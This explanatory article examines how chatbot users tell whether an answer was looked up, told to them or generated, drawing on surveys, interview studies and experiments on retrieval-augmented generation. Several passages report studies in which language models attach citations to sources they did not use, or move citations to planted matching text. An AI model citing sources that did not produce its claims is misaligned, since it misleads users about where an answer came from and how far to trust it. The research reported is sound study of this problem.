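# How users decide whether a chatbot's answer was looked up, told to them or merely generated

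## Where can a chatbot's answer come from, and why does it matter as evidence?

A chatbot is a program that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that developers fit to enormous collections of writing. Millions of people now ask these programs factual questions they once would have typed into a search engine or asked a colleague. The replies are written in much the same fluent prose however they were produced, so the reader has to judge whether a reply is a record the system found, a report from something that knows, or text the system generated because it was likely.

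People judge where a chatbot's answer came from using a folk model, also called a "folk theory" or "mental model", which is an informal and often partly unspoken account of how a chatbot produces its answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the style of explanation, and that researchers can hold such models alongside technical ones. Each misconception on Lin's list exaggerates a true feature of the technology. Two of them give opposing accounts of where answers come from. One treats the model as a giant lookup table whose output is copied text, while the other treats every chatbot as mere autocomplete and so overlooks products that search the web or run other software. Lin doesn't count how many people make each mistake, but cites user studies in which people confused generating an answer with searching for one.

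### How a language model produces text

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The system then picks the most likely token or draws one at random, favouring the likely ones. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* gives the example of "Harry", after which the model might predict "Styles" or "Potter". The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training so that the model predicts real text well. Further training on sample answers and human ratings changes the same weights, but they stay fixed in ordinary use.

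Lin separates three kinds of memory from which facts can enter this process. Parametric memory is what the weights retain of the training text, in a compressed and lossy form. Contextual memory is the current input: the question, the conversation so far and any documents the system has added. External memory is everything stored outside the model, such as user profiles, company files and search indexes, and it affects an answer only when the product copies some of it into the input. Padovani and Nissim (2026), in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?*, make the same point on a card for a public jigsaw puzzle, under the heading "ChatGPT is not a database". They explain that the model itself has no lookup procedure. A search happens outside it, and the page it finds may disagree with the model's own answer.

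### One question by three routes

A user asks a chatbot when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born, and it replies, "April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan." The chatbot could have arrived at that answer in three ways.

In unaided generation, the system opens no document, and its input contains the question and some general instructions but no information about Shannon. Many texts in the training data give Shannon's dates, and training has adjusted the weights so that "1916" is a very probable continuation. If asked about an obscure engineer whose birthday appeared in the training data once or never, the system would still give a date in the same kind of sentence, but the date would be much more likely to be wrong.

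In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model then generates an answer from them. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of technical documentation, uses Claude Shannon's birthday as its worked example. The model first generates a line announcing a search and then a query, "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the query and add the result, Wikipedia's article on Shannon, to the input. The model then generates a sentence saying that Shannon was born in 1916 in Petoskey, with a citation that includes a short extract from the article. (The extract gives his dates of birth and death but breaks off before any birthplace, so the extract alone supports the date but not the place.) Having the article in the input makes the right date more probable, but the model still generates the sentence.

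An after-the-fact citation is a link that the system finds and attaches after it has written the answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) calls this "post-generation attribution" and describes the system using both the question and its answer to search for something to cite. Google once offered a visible version of this in Gemini, where users could press a button to double-check a reply. According to Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a set of notes on interface design, they then saw progress messages such as "Searching on Google" before coloured highlights appeared on the text. A green highlight meant that Google Search had found similar content, but Google warned that the accompanying link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used" for its response. Users who pressed the button could tell that the check came after the answer was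 written. When a system adds links without being asked, the answer about Shannon can look just like one produced by a search.

Even when a system first retrieves a passage containing the answer, the model may still produce the answer from its weights and cite the passage because it matches. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the answer also depended on that source.

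Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether planting words in a passage could make a model cite it. They gave a small open model five passages per question and had it cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words of the model's own answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. One could object that the altered passage now contained a little support for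 the answer. The test shows that matching words can change which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false version throughout the retrieved passages and asked the model again. If the model gave the false version, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, which no longer appeared in any of them, it had used its weights. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from the weights. In the four models that cited regularly, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about as often as claims that did come from the passages. The exact rates need some caution because they depend partly on how implausible the edit was. For the model with 14 billion weights, the share of claims from the weights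 was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. All six models were also small compared with commercial assistants.

Whether something was looked up or generated is therefore a question to ask about a particular answer, and sometimes only a particular sentence, rather than about ChatGPT or Gemini as products. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) broke answers that followed a web search into single claims and compared each claim with the cited and retrieved pages. The citation placed right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, and other citations in the same answer supported more. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims matched pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing the system had retrieved.

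### When assistants search, and what the user sees

In the assistants of 2026, the model usually triggers the search itself by generating a search request instead of a reply. Anthropic describes Claude as searching when a question depends on current or changing information, and as answering directly when it concerns established facts, mathematics or basic science. That rule could support either choice for Shannon's birthday, which is an established fact, yet Claude searches for it in Anthropic's own example. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also search when a question would benefit from current information, and users can turn search on manually. The system rewrites the question as one or more shorter queries and may send more after the first results come back.

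Models from different companies vary greatly in how often they search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through the companies' programming interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat used search on 140 of them, DeepSeek's model on 584, xAI's Grok on 766 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Part of the difference comes from the instructions that companies add to the input. When the researchers gave another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made. Search was rarer in everyday use. Volunteers donated conversations containing about 691,000 exchanges with ChatGPT, and only about 6% of those exchanges involved a web search, though the share rose over time.

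Systems may look up least when asked plain factual questions. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that when Google's AI-written search summaries drew on two pages or fewer, the queries tended to be short requests for a fact, such as the capital of South Korea. A system may answer without visiting a web page even when search is enabled. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 14,000 answers given in spring 2025 by systems with search enabled. The logs recorded no page visits for 24% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 34% of those from Google's Gemini, though the logs may have been incomplete. Both companies have since replaced those models.

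The screen gives users only partial clues about where an answer came from. ChatGPT can place citations in the text and offer a Sources button, which opens a list of cited pages and other relevant links. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the button had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini's button also mixes sources with related content, and that some replies have no button. A listed link may therefore be the source of the answer or only further reading. Asking the chatbot does not settle the matter either, since Gemini can misdescribe how it works, including how it cites sources, according to Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*.

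### Retrieval, testimony and generation

Users who cannot see where a chatbot's answer came from will still make some assumption about its source, and each assumption raises a different question.

Retrieval means finding existing documents or records and answering from them. Someone who thinks an answer was retrieved will want to know who compiled the record, whether it is up to date, and whether it contains what was attributed to it. Testimony means telling someone that something is so and inviting them to believe it on the speaker's word, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Someone who takes an answer as testimony will want to know whether the speaker is competent and sincere. Generation means producing text piece by piece from learned probabilities. Someone who thinks an answer was generated will want to know how often text of this sort from this system is true.

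Readers can be wrong about how a chatbot produced an answer. If the sentence about Shannon came from the weights alone, it could be wrong because the weights hold too little information about him. A reader who thinks the sentence was retrieved may wonder which encyclopedia it came from, then trust it because encyclopedias usually get birthdays right. A reader who takes it as testimony may trust it because a chatbot has no reason to lie about an engineer. To judge whether the model learned enough about Shannon, both readers would need to know how often it is right about the birthdays of people about as famous as he is.

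### How much weight an answer deserves

Evidential weight is how much an answer changes, or should change, a person's confidence that something is true. For example, suppose someone has no idea whether Shannon was born before 1920 and puts the chance at 50%. They ask an answerer who is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the answerer says yes. Over 100 such questions, half of which have the true answer yes, this answerer would say yes correctly 45 times and wrongly 5 times. Since 90% of those yeses are correct, the person should now be 90% confident. An answerer who is right 60% of the time would say yes correctly 30 times and wrongly 20 times, which justifies 60% confidence. If the answerer is right only half the time, the person's confidence should stay at 50%.

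The general rule, for a prior probability p and an answerer who is right with probability r, is

confidence after a "yes" = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − r)).

If the person had started doubtful, at 20%, the better answerer would raise that to about 69% and the weaker one to only about 27%.

The formula has no term for where the answer came from. Origin matters only as a clue to r, the answer's reliability, though it is often a good clue. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a set of short factual questions meant to test what models can recall without help, and notes that models score almost perfectly on them once they can use tools such as search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a larger suite of tests that scores recall and search separately. In the results given in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 reached 55.8% on recall and 77.7%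 on search, and Claude 4.5 Opus reached 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts use different questions, so the gaps do not measure what search adds. Recall accuracy also depends on the questions. On a newer test of factual recall across several professional fields, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a best accuracy of 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but the rate could be far higher for the birthday of a famous scientist and far lower for that of a minor one.

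Retrieval can also make an answer less reliable, because an answer can match its source perfectly and still be false. If a model is right from its weights on 90% of questions like the one about Shannon, but would be right on only 60% after searching careless web pages, its unaided answer deserves more weight. In the second half of 2025, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues questioned four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked (*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, 2025). About 14% of the conversations with GPT-4o and 15% of those with GPT-5 included a disinformation source, compared with roughly 4% for Perplexity and Qwen Chat. Qwen Chat seldom cited unreliable sites, but when it did, those sites supported around 60% of the factual statements in the reply.

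Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, ran them again with search turned off, and had a language model rate both sets of answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. Search raised the score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek, but the score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. These ratings are rough, since across the quality measures the automated judge came within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time, but they suggest that searching does not always make an answer better.

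The same data show that judging an answer by whether links appear can be misleading. For all four models, answers given without a search scored higher than those given with one (3.97 against 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, and 4.36 against 3.29 for Claude), probably because the models skipped the search on easier questions. But within ChatGPT's answers that did follow a search, claims that matched none of the retrieved pages scored 2.84 on average, while claims with a supporting citation next to them scored 3.47.

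A chatbot may generate an answer first and then search for a page to cite. If the reader opens the page and finds Shannon's date of birth there, the page is evidence for the answer, however the link was found. The link alone is much weaker evidence, because a system that searches for pages that agree with its answer may find one even when the answer is wrong. Software that checks whether a source supports a claim will not reveal where the claim came from. The checker that Abbas and colleagues used did no better than chance at distinguishing claims that came from the weights from claims that came from the passages. Whether links make people believe an answer more is a separate, experimental question.

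### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

People may give an answer more or less weight than it deserves, and researchers have to watch what people do to measure how much weight they give it. Reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it. Stated trust is what people report when asked, typically on a scale. A student may rate chatbots as untrustworthy and still paste the answer into an essay, while a librarian may say they trust chatbots highly and still look everything up. Some studies therefore measure both reliance and stated trust. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, while software logged their exchanges with the chatbot and a browser extension counted the web pages they opened. Earlier work had often just asked people whether they consulted other sources.

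For numerical questions a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose a person first guesses that a building is 100 metres tall, a chatbot says 200, and the person settles on 140. The weight of advice is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.4. It would be 0 if the person ignored the chatbot and 1 if they adopted its figure. The measure is undefined when the first guess and the advice are the same, and it does not suit yes/no questions, for which researchers can instead count how often people adopt the chatbot's answer or switch to it.

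Whether a weight of 0.4 is appropriate depends on the building's true height. If the building is 200 metres tall, the person moved too little, and if it is 100 metres tall, they should not have moved at all. Overreliance means adopting wrong answers, while appropriate reliance means adopting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Lowering reliance across the board is therefore not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, eight of them right, and a warning leads a user to reject four they would otherwise have accepted, one wrong and three right. The warning has reduced overreliance, but the user has lost three right answers and avoided only one mistake.

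## How many people think a chatbot looks its answers up?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. Of these, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Mishra, an education scholar, reported the other two answers from the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Of the adults surveyed, 28% chose the option counted as correct, that the system guesses which words should come next, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply. The pollsters weighted the sample to match the adult population, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 45% and 28%.

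The same poll had questions on what chatbots do, how they learn to write and what "hallucination" means. The table gives the shares Mishra reports, which leave out a few respondents on two questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text, 86%; play video games, 5%; control robots, 5%; manage spreadsheets, 4% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text, 39%; programmers wrote rules for how to write, 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions, 23% |
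| What happens when you ask it something? | It looks up the exact answer in a database, 45%; it guesses the next words from learned patterns, 28%; it follows a script, 21%; a human writes the answer, 6% |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up, 51%; it creates images in its mind, 21%; too many questions overwhelm it, 18% |

About 30% of the respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. Frequent users did better than non-users on the question about how AI learns to write. But regular use made no difference on the question about how chatbots answer, where 27% of regular users chose guessing and 44% chose the database. This would be expected if people can't tell from the screen whether a reply was looked up or generated, because even hundreds of conversations would then teach them little about how chatbots answer.

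Respondents' answers to the separate questions don't form one consistent account of how a chatbot works. Only 23% believed that people had typed in the answers to millions of questions, which would give the chatbot a database to consult. Even if all of them also chose the database option, another 22% of the sample must have combined the database with some other story about training. Many of these people may imagine that the system stored a great many books and websites. Similarly, at least 23% of the sample knew what a hallucination is but didn't choose next-word guessing, so people can learn that chatbots make things up without learning how they produce text.

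Mishra worries that people who picture a chatbot looking up its answers will place unwarranted trust in them. The poll did not measure reliance, and testing that idea would take experiments. Other polls suggest that people who picture a database often have only modest trust in AI. A March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. If the database picture was as common among them as in the Searchlight sample, more than half of the people who held it did not trust AI-generated information even most of the time. The Pew Research Center asked Americans who had come across AI summaries in search results how much they trusted them, and 53% had at least some trust but only 6% had a lot.

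### Problems with the multiple-choice question

The four shares on the question about answering add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not choose "don't know". If so, people with no idea had to pick an answer. If they had picked at random, a quarter of them would have chosen the human writer, and since only 6% of the sample chose that option, at most 24% of the sample can have done so. Removing them would take 6 points off every answer, leaving the database at 39% and next-word guessing at 22%, so random choice can't account for the database's lead. But people who don't know seldom choose at random. They are more likely to pick whatever sounds most like a computer, and a database sounds more like one than a script or a guess does.

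The correct option was worded "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". This is a fair but loose description of drawing a likely token, but in everyday English "guessing" also implies not knowing the answer. Someone whose chatbot is usually right could reject the option for that reason, whatever they believe about the mechanism. Lin includes "just next-token predictors" among the slogans that can turn into folk theories, so some of the 28% may have chosen the option because they recognised the phrase, without understanding it. A poll with a single wording can't show which effect was larger.

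The most serious problem is that some of the "wrong" answers were partly right, because by August 2025 ChatGPT and Gemini could both search the web. ChatGPT seldom did so in everyday use, but many people come across the same technology inside a search engine. Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026) counted seeing an AI-written summary above Google's ordinary results as using Gemini, and only 39% of its past-week Gemini users had typed a question into Gemini's own site or app. A person who knows Gemini mainly from those summaries has good reason to think it looks things up.

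Even in those cases, the model generates its reply from the pages that the search found, so "looking up the exact answer in a database" is wrong about the last step. None of the four options described a system that both searches and generates, so a respondent who fully understood retrieval-augmented generation would have had to choose between the database, which omits the writing, and the guess, which omits the search. The 45% therefore combines people who think that every answer is stored somewhere with people who have watched a chatbot search and chose the nearest option. Mishra's conclusion that 72% got the question wrong overstates how many people hold a false picture, though we can't tell from these data by how much. The script answer, which 21% chose, is harder to defend, unless those respondents were thinking of the customer-service bots that do work from one.

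The hallucination question has a different weakness, since it tests vocabulary. Someone who thinks "hallucinate" only means seeing things may still know that ChatGPT invents book titles. The result therefore may not support Mishra's reading that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

### What people say in their own words

Researchers can avoid suggesting a mechanism to people by asking them to describe it themselves. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." with the best metaphor for how AI works. After removing responses that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20.

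Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10% of the metaphors, and brains another 10%. Search engines (9%) and libraries and encyclopedias (5%) both find or store existing information. Their combined share of about 14% is less than a third of the share who chose the database in the Searchlight poll. Teachers (3%) and friends (2%) are closer to testimony. The group closest to generation was the "synthesizer" (3%), which covers painters and others who combine materials into something new. One participant described a computer predicting the next word, but such answers were too rare or too scattered to form their own group.

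The 14% can't replace the 45% as an estimate. Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, which some participants took to mean image generators or the Terminator, and many people answered with what AI is good for or how they feel about it. Someone who compares AI to a hammer hasn't said where its answers come from, and may still believe that it looks them up in a database. Some metaphors also imply a lookup without naming one. A participant in the library group compared AI to a librarian who can recite what is in every book, which combines a collection of records with a speaker. A school student in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* called generative AI a brain "because it collects data and makes it meaningful". That reason is better evidence of how the student thinks AI works than the word "brain" is.

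The change over time is easier to interpret, because Cheng and colleagues asked a new sample the same question each month. Comparisons to search engines and computers fell, while those to teachers, friends and assistants rose. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. Products were gaining web search during part of this period, so one might have expected more comparisons to search engines if people had simply been describing what the software did. Metaphors unrelated to lookup best predicted stated trust. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

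### Students, users and other countries

*GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) tested 568 US undergraduates in March and May 2024 with 14 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. The wrong options were based on known misunderstandings, including the idea that these models simply search the web. An algorithm then grouped students with similar answers and described each group by its most common answers. In one group, with 28% of the students, the typical answers were that language models "search the data available to them" and that they search a database for the code that best matches a programming problem.

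The share of students who believed that a chatbot looks its answers up in a database could be higher or lower than 28%, because members of a group need not all give its typical answer, and students in the other two groups could have chosen the same options. The size of the group also depends on the method. One test pointed to eight groups, but the researchers chose three after comparing several other measures. Almost half of the sample studied computer science, so the figure for students in general would probably be different.

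The grouping does show that people can believe both that a model looks answers up and that it works as a person does. When asked why language models get multiplication wrong, the same group typically answered that models work through the sum step by step, as people do, and make mistakes. The option about searching available data also said that the model then *generates* an answer, so the students who chose it had not ruled out generation. Some people in interviews also hold two views at once, which a question that allows only one answer can't record.

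This group also had high expectations, typically rating a chatbot "very likely" to succeed at most of the 17 tasks the researchers described. Its members believed that chatbots both search and reason like humans, so the study can't show which belief went with the optimism. Among all the students, those who knew more about generative AI overestimated chatbots less often. Frequent users knew more, but they overestimated chatbots slightly more than less frequent users with the same knowledge.

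*Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, comes closer to ordinary users but reveals less about how they think the models work. It covered 500 American users of language models in January 2025. Of the half who were asked, 68% said they used the models for "searching to find facts quickly, like a search engine". But someone can use ChatGPT in place of Google while knowing that it works differently. Many respondents also described the models in human terms: 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves, and 69% said the one they used most acted, at least a small amount of the time, as if it could think and reason. The published question closest to how users think the models work was about who should be responsible for openness about how the models generate their answers, and 58% named the models' creators.

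*The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search* (Greussing, Guenther and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,320 people in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in July and August 2023. Respondents answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to nine statements about AI. On average, they got 3.5 of the six statements about how the technology works right, and 1.5 of the three about the quality of its information. "I don't know" was a common answer in every country, which suggests that a poll without that option may count many unsure people as holding a belief. These are combined scores, so they don't show what share of people in each country think a chatbot looks its answers up.

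Respondents' scores on how AI works correlated only weakly (0.20) with their scores on how good its information is. The Taiwanese respondents who used ChatGPT to look for scientific information averaged more than four out of six on the first but only one out of three on the second. Across all seven countries, people who used ChatGPT this way averaged 4.1 right answers about how AI works, against 3.4 for non-users. As with the American students, use and knowledge went together, but this may be because better-informed people took up chatbots sooner.

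These studies make it likely that some form of lookup is among the most common explanations people in the United States have for how a chatbot answers, and that only a minority think it predicts the next word. They don't support any particular percentage. They are also becoming dated, because the number of chatbot users is growing quickly. According to Pew figures that TechSpot reported in 2026, 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and most of them use chatbots to search for information.

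### What a better question would ask

A better survey would ask about a particular answer instead of "a tool like ChatGPT". Respondents could see a reply that gives Claude Shannon's birthday, first without links and later with some, and answer two questions about each version. One would ask whether the system opened any documents after it received the question. The other would ask how it produced the sentence, with options such as copying it from a document, writing it from documents it had just found, or writing it from patterns it learned in training. Both questions would also need the options "it could be either" and "I don't know". For a reply without links, "it could be either" would often be the best answer.

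The pollsters could test how much the word "guessing" matters by showing it to a random half of the sample and "predicting" or "working out" to the other half. If the share choosing that option rose by 15 points with the milder wording, the original 28% would reflect the word more than people's beliefs about how chatbots work.

Asking people what a chatbot will do would avoid some of these difficulties, because they can answer without technical vocabulary. For example, a survey could ask what a chatbot without web access would do if asked for the birthday of an engineer whose date of birth appears in no document. People who think it searches a database should expect it to find nothing, while people who think it generates answers should expect that it might give a wrong date. When Rismanchian and colleagues asked a similar question, 44% of the students who used ChatGPT-3.5 thought a chatbot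 would probably be able to name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl, although that version had no internet access and its training data ended in 2023. Those students may have believed that it looks up the news, or that its training was more recent than it was. Also asking whether the same chatbot could give today's football scores would help distinguish these explanations.

None of these surveys had people read a reply and say where they thought it came from, or how sure they were. Someone who ticks "database" in a poll may still think that a recipe, a medical answer with links and a poem about their cat were produced in different ways.

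## How do users work out where a particular answer came from?

Surveys mostly ask people about chatbots in general. To find out how people judge a particular answer, researchers have watched small groups use a chatbot, asked them to think aloud and questioned them about the replies on the screen. These studies are too small to measure how common a belief is, but they show what people look at and how they reason from it.

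### Explaining a single answer

*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 people who regularly used chatbots to find information. The researchers interviewed each person for about 15 minutes, watched them complete four search tasks and then interviewed them again. The tasks were to find a substitute for a recipe ingredient, learn about an art movement, choose an email service and identify a mushroom.

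For each task, participants used a different version of a chatbot that the researchers had built. All four versions searched the web through Google and gave what they found to OpenAI's GPT-4, which then wrote the answer. They differed only in what appeared on the screen:

- The plain version displayed only the answer, much as ChatGPT did at the time.
- The version with sources added a numbered list of links below the answer.
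- The version with a query also displayed the search terms that the system had written from the user's question and the earlier conversation.
- The version with a check added the question "Is the response in source documents?" and an automatic yes or no.

Most participants knew roughly how chatbots work. Almost all mentioned large language models and data from the internet, and one compared the system to an extreme version of the word suggestions on a phone. They found it much harder to explain a single answer. Eleven of the 16 were unclear about how the data, the model and their own question combined to produce a reply, and some spoke of a "database" that the system searched or filtered. Participant P10 had heard that the system calculates the "next word based on its training data", but then described it as taking the question and finding "some corresponding resources in this database".

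Both of P10's descriptions are partly true, since a system can search before it generates an answer. P10 and most of the other participants had trouble combining the two to explain the reply they were reading.

Participants liked the lists of sources and noticed them more than any other addition. They often opened the links to check an answer or to read further. But only three participants, who already knew that some chatbots could search, took the links as a sign that this one had searched. Some of the others weren't sure what the links were for, because they had used chatbots that invented links, or had used the Gemini button that looks for sources after the model has written its answer.

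The search query helped a little. In two cases, a participant who saw both the query and the sources realised that the system might have searched the web. P14, for example, suggested that the system had run the query and returned some of the top results from Google. Most participants who noticed the query instead copied it into a search engine to continue the task themselves.

Average satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, was 5.00 for the plain version, 4.60 for the version with sources, 3.38 for the version with a query and 4.33 for the version with a check. These scores don't establish that people dislike seeing how a system produced its answer, because everyone used the versions in the same order, from plainest to fullest. The researchers chose this order because they worried that disappearing features would confuse people, but it means the lower scores could come from tiredness or a bad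 answer earlier in the session. Ratings also varied widely, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 2.4 points, and participants received answers of different quality because the searches were live.

Some of the dissatisfaction may also have been justified. P2 looked at a link for the mushroom task, found that the page had nothing to do with mushrooms, and decided to check all the other websites. P2 would not have seen that mistake in the plain version. If sources make people less satisfied by exposing bad answers, people may be less satisfied and still judge the answers better.

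The sample was unusual in that the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and all 14 who gave their details had at least a master's degree. Seven worked in or studied design, and six computer science. Participants rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average. If people like these can't explain a single answer, most other users probably can't either. The finding about links may be more out of date, because few chatbots could search when the study took place. People who now see chatbots search every day may connect links with searching more readily.

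### Copilot as a search engine that summarises

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft's Copilot, a commercial chatbot that does search and is built into the Edge browser. The participants were 20 students at a London university who had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot. They used it to look up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient of their choice, then to plan a weekend visit to a city, with transport, a museum and a restaurant. After each task, the interviewer asked why Copilot had included this information and why it had chosen these websites.

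The most common view was that Copilot runs a web search based on the user's request and summarises the results. One student thought it had "made its own search" and then produced a concise list. The researchers call this "surprisingly close" to how Copilot works, since it searches Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and the model uses the results to write its answer.

The students had strong hints, however. While they waited for a reply, Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". The interviewers had also begun each session by asking Copilot for the day's weather in London, partly to show that it had live information. The question about why Copilot had chosen these websites also implied that it had chosen some. The study therefore shows that people can form a fairly accurate picture when they have good hints, but not how many would do so without them.

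*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an earlier interview study, reported that some ChatGPT users already imagined a live keyword search, either of the internet or of a database drawn from it, followed by a synthesis of the results. Four participants treated the process as something like magic, and everyone who described a single trained model generating the reply had a technical background. ChatGPT seldom had access to the web at that time, so the users who imagined a search were usually wrong. People in the later Copilot study described much the same process, but by then the description fit the product.

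Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, 2026) used focus groups to study how people without technical training form folk theories about chatbots. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from using chatbots, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. These theories then shaped how they used chatbots. The students in Seymour and colleagues' study did something similar within an hour, combining what Copilot displayed with what they knew about Google.

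The comparison with Google misled the students about some things. Many expected the same question to bring the same answer later if the sources had not changed. That would be true if Copilot only displayed its search results, but a model that draws tokens partly at random can write a different answer from the same pages. The students also widely agreed that Copilot chose popular information, but they meant different things by "popular". Some thought it used the top search results or the pages with the most clicks, while another thought it repeated whatever most sources had written about honey. That student was talking about how Copilot selected its sources, but the remark also fairly describes what a model is likely to retain from its training data.

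Students also applied their worries about search advertising to Copilot. P07 knew that companies can pay to appear high in Google's results and wondered whether they could pay to appear in Copilot's answers too. Students often became suspicious when a result seemed out of place. Links to Microsoft's own pages bothered them less, because they expected a company to favour itself. The interviews contain no evidence that advertisers had influenced the links, but they do show that a folk model of the system affects what people question. Someone who thinks the system retrieved an answer asks who got it to the top of the list and may not consider whether the model made it up.

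For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about booking hotels through Gemini and ChatGPT. Some interviewees saw the chatbot as a representative of its parent company, though the study was mainly about privacy.

### The link about thyme

Most students in Seymour and colleagues' study knew that chatbots can make things up, and said they would check anything with real consequences. But on factual questions, seeing citations was usually enough to reassure them. One student, P16, saw no reason to visit a cited website if the answer already contained the information needed. The researchers suggest that students may be especially inclined to trust citations because they expect a citation in an academic paper to support the sentence beside it.

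One student, P04, did open a citation after asking about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. P04 chose the link partly because addresses ending in .org or .org.uk are "usually more legitimate". The page also appeared to come from part of Britain's National Health Service, which seemed reassuring. P04 didn't notice that the page had nothing to do with the herb until the interviewer asked what the website was about. "Thyme" was part of a mnemonic for training people to talk with someone in distress.

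P04 still thought the answer was correct. When the interviewer asked why, P04 pointed to "how logical it is" and said that excessive bleeding or bruising seemed a possible drawback. The irrelevant link raised some doubt, but P04 had no other evidence and relied on whether the text sounded plausible. Text generated without a source usually sounds plausible too, so plausibility is a poor way to tell whether Copilot had looked the claim up.

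The link was probably evidence that Copilot had run a search, since a search for pages about thyme could easily return a website with "thyme" in its address. But the page didn't support the claim about bleeding. P04 needed to know both whether Copilot had looked something up and whether what it found supported the sentence, and the link helped with the first at most.

Students who planned to check an answer often said they would use Google or another search engine. This may help because they could compare several pages. But if Copilot had summarised a false claim from a highly ranked page, they could find the same page and take it as independent confirmation.

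### When the chatbot could not search

The students using Copilot were largely right to assume that it had searched. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied conversations with a chatbot for which that assumption was always wrong. It could not open web pages, run programs or produce images. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and date from April 2023 to May 2024.

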